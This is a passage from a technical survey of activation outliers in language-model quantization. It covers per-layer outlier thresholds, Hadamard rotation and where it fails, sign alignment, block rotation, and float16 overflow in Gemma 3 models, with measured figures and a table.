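In the largest model, protecting the outlier dimensions, which are only about 0.1% of the total, removes almost all of the damage. In the smallest model, protecting them hardly helps, so most of the damage there must have another cause.

A fixed cutoff of 6 assumes that activations have a similar scale everywhere. Because magnitudes tend to grow with depth, *OSC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each layer, at five times the layer's mean magnitude. Zhang and colleagues chose this factor by experiment, so that most groups of dimensions would contain an outlier but not too many values would be included. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the threshold would be between 1.6 and 3.9 and would flag between 100 and 400 activations, compared with four under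 the Sun criterion. Because the threshold uses the mean, it is prone to masking.

Newer 4-bit formats give every 16 or 32 neighboring values their own scale, so Zhang and colleagues choose one dimension in each group to keep in 16 bits. They pick the dimension that most often holds the group's largest value among tokens above the threshold. In Qwen3-8B, that dimension holds the largest value at 60–80% of these tokens in the attention inputs, but at only 20–35% in the inputs to the last step of the feed-forward block. A fixed list of dimensions works poorly there, so they use an 8-bit format for that step. The complete method lowers average accuracy by 2.19 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 1.12 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

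Kaliaperumal uses 64 text samples to look for vulnerable layers instead of individual dimensions. Kurtosis rises from 9 in BERT's embeddings to 41 in layer 2 and 271 in layer 11. The share of energy in the top 1% of dimensions, about eight out of 768, rises from 15% to 55%. The energy share is more useful than kurtosis for choosing a remedy, because a high share indicates that a few dimensions dominate and that separate scales might help. Accuracy was 66.12% when the dimensions were split into three groups with their own scales, and 86.18% with four groups. Keeping the most vulnerable layers in 16 bits restored accuracy to 89.42%.

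### Spreading the extremes by rotation

Rotation removes the need to protect particular dimensions. The Hadamard rotations described earlier spread a large value over many dimensions. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this lowers the maximum that sets the scale. The next weight matrix then undoes the rotation.

Rotation is often essential at four bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found their models unusable at that precision without it. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* reports that rotation lowered the maximum for every sampled token in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including tokens outside the range where its theorem guarantees a reduction.

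But a lower maximum does not guarantee a smaller error. A vector of four values shows why:

$$(1,\ 100,\ 1,\ 1) \to (51.5,\ -49.5,\ 49.5,\ -49.5)$$

The rotation halves the maximum, but all the outputs are close to 50 or −50. With four bits, the step is 51.5/7, or about 7.4, and all four values round to 51.5 or −51.5. Undoing the rotation gives (0, 103, 0, 0), while rounding the original vector gives (0, 100, 0, 0). Both methods lose the three small values, but rotation also distorts the large one.

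In *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) found that rotation usually reduced the error of four-bit rounding in LLaMA2-7B, but increased it at the inputs to the last feed-forward step in layers 2 and 31, which contain massive outliers. Their remedy is to shrink the large dimensions, move the difference into the weights, and then rotate. They tested one 128-token text and measured only the error of each layer's output, so the effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

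Gim and colleagues keep the rotation but change its signs so that the largest value contributes positively to every output. In the four-value example, this gives (51.5, 49.5, 49.5, 49.5). A scale that covers only 49.5 to 51.5 can then preserve the small differences. They use an energy test to identify the tokens that need this change. If the other values are roughly Gaussian after rotation, the outputs form two separate peaks only when the largest value has more energy than all the others combined.

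In the reported LLaMA2-7B token with a value of 1,510, the other entries have an RMS of about 0.55. After an ordinary rotation, the four-bit quantization step is about 2.2, still four times a typical entry. If the signs were aligned and the scale covered only the occupied range, the step could fall to about 0.17.

How much this improves overall perplexity depends on the model. In LLaMA3-70B, aligning the signs lowered perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88, compared with 2.86 before quantization. In LLaMA2-7B, it made almost no difference (6.06 against 6.05, averaged over ten seeds). Both comparisons use scales that need not be centered on zero. Adopting such scales had already lowered LLaMA3-70B's perplexity from 6.60 to 6.16, a larger drop than aligning the signs produced.

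A partial rotation can leave outliers. Some software can't build a full Hadamard rotation for every vector length, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested rotating blocks of dimensions separately. In Qwen3-4B, one input still had a crest factor of 7.0 after rotation in 19 blocks of 512 dimensions. Using a full rotation instead cut the loss of trivia accuracy from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, where block rotation had already lowered the crest factor to 4.1, a full rotation made little difference.

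Rotation can also do harm when each scale covers only a few values. *FLAMIA* (2026) rounded attention queries and keys to four bits and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting attention output and the original. With outlier dimensions in the keys, rotation raised the similarity from 0.749 to 0.816 in the MXFP4 format but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4. NVFP4 has a separate scale for every 16 values, so an outlier affects only its own group unless rotation spreads it into all the groups.

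### Numbers too large for 16 bits

A large activation can cause a failure even without a shared rounding scale. In float16, values above about 65,500 become infinity. Normalization then divides infinity by infinity, which gives an invalid result, and the next matrix multiplication spreads that result to the token's other values.

Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3*, report that they found this failure in Google's Gemma 3 models while developing the training software Unsloth. Activations exceeded the float16 limit in models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The problem affects older graphics processors that can do fast 16-bit arithmetic only in float16, and using bfloat16, which newer processors also support, avoids it. Owen and colleagues cite an explanation that the excess comes from successive normalization steps within each layer, where the output normalization produces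 very large values.

The survey by Chen and colleagues shows why a median would give no warning. These figures come from one representative layer per model:

| Model | Largest activation | Median of the peak's token | Ratio | Above the float16 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 | Yes |
| Gemma3-4B-it | 245,760 | 86.5 | about 2,800 | Yes |
| Gemma2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | about 1,300 | Yes |
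| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 | No |
| Gemma2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | about 59 | No |

Overflow depends on absolute size, so the right statistic is the per-layer maximum, measured in a format with a wider range than float16. The median does not reliably predict overflow. Gemma2-2B has a higher median than Gemma3-27B-it, but its largest value in the listed layer is far below the float16 limit. The max-to-median ratio is also unreliable, since it is higher in Qwen3-8B than in two of the models that overflow.

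Overflow can occur during matrix multiplication as well as in hidden states. Dettmers and colleagues warned in 2022 that outliers could make 16-bit training unstable, because multiplying vectors with entries around 60 can exceed the float16 maximum of 65,504. Each product is 3,600, so 19 of them with the same sign add up to 68,400. Unsloth's remedy stores intermediate activations in bfloat16, does the matrix multiplications in float16 for speed, and uses 32-bit numbers for other operations such as normalization.
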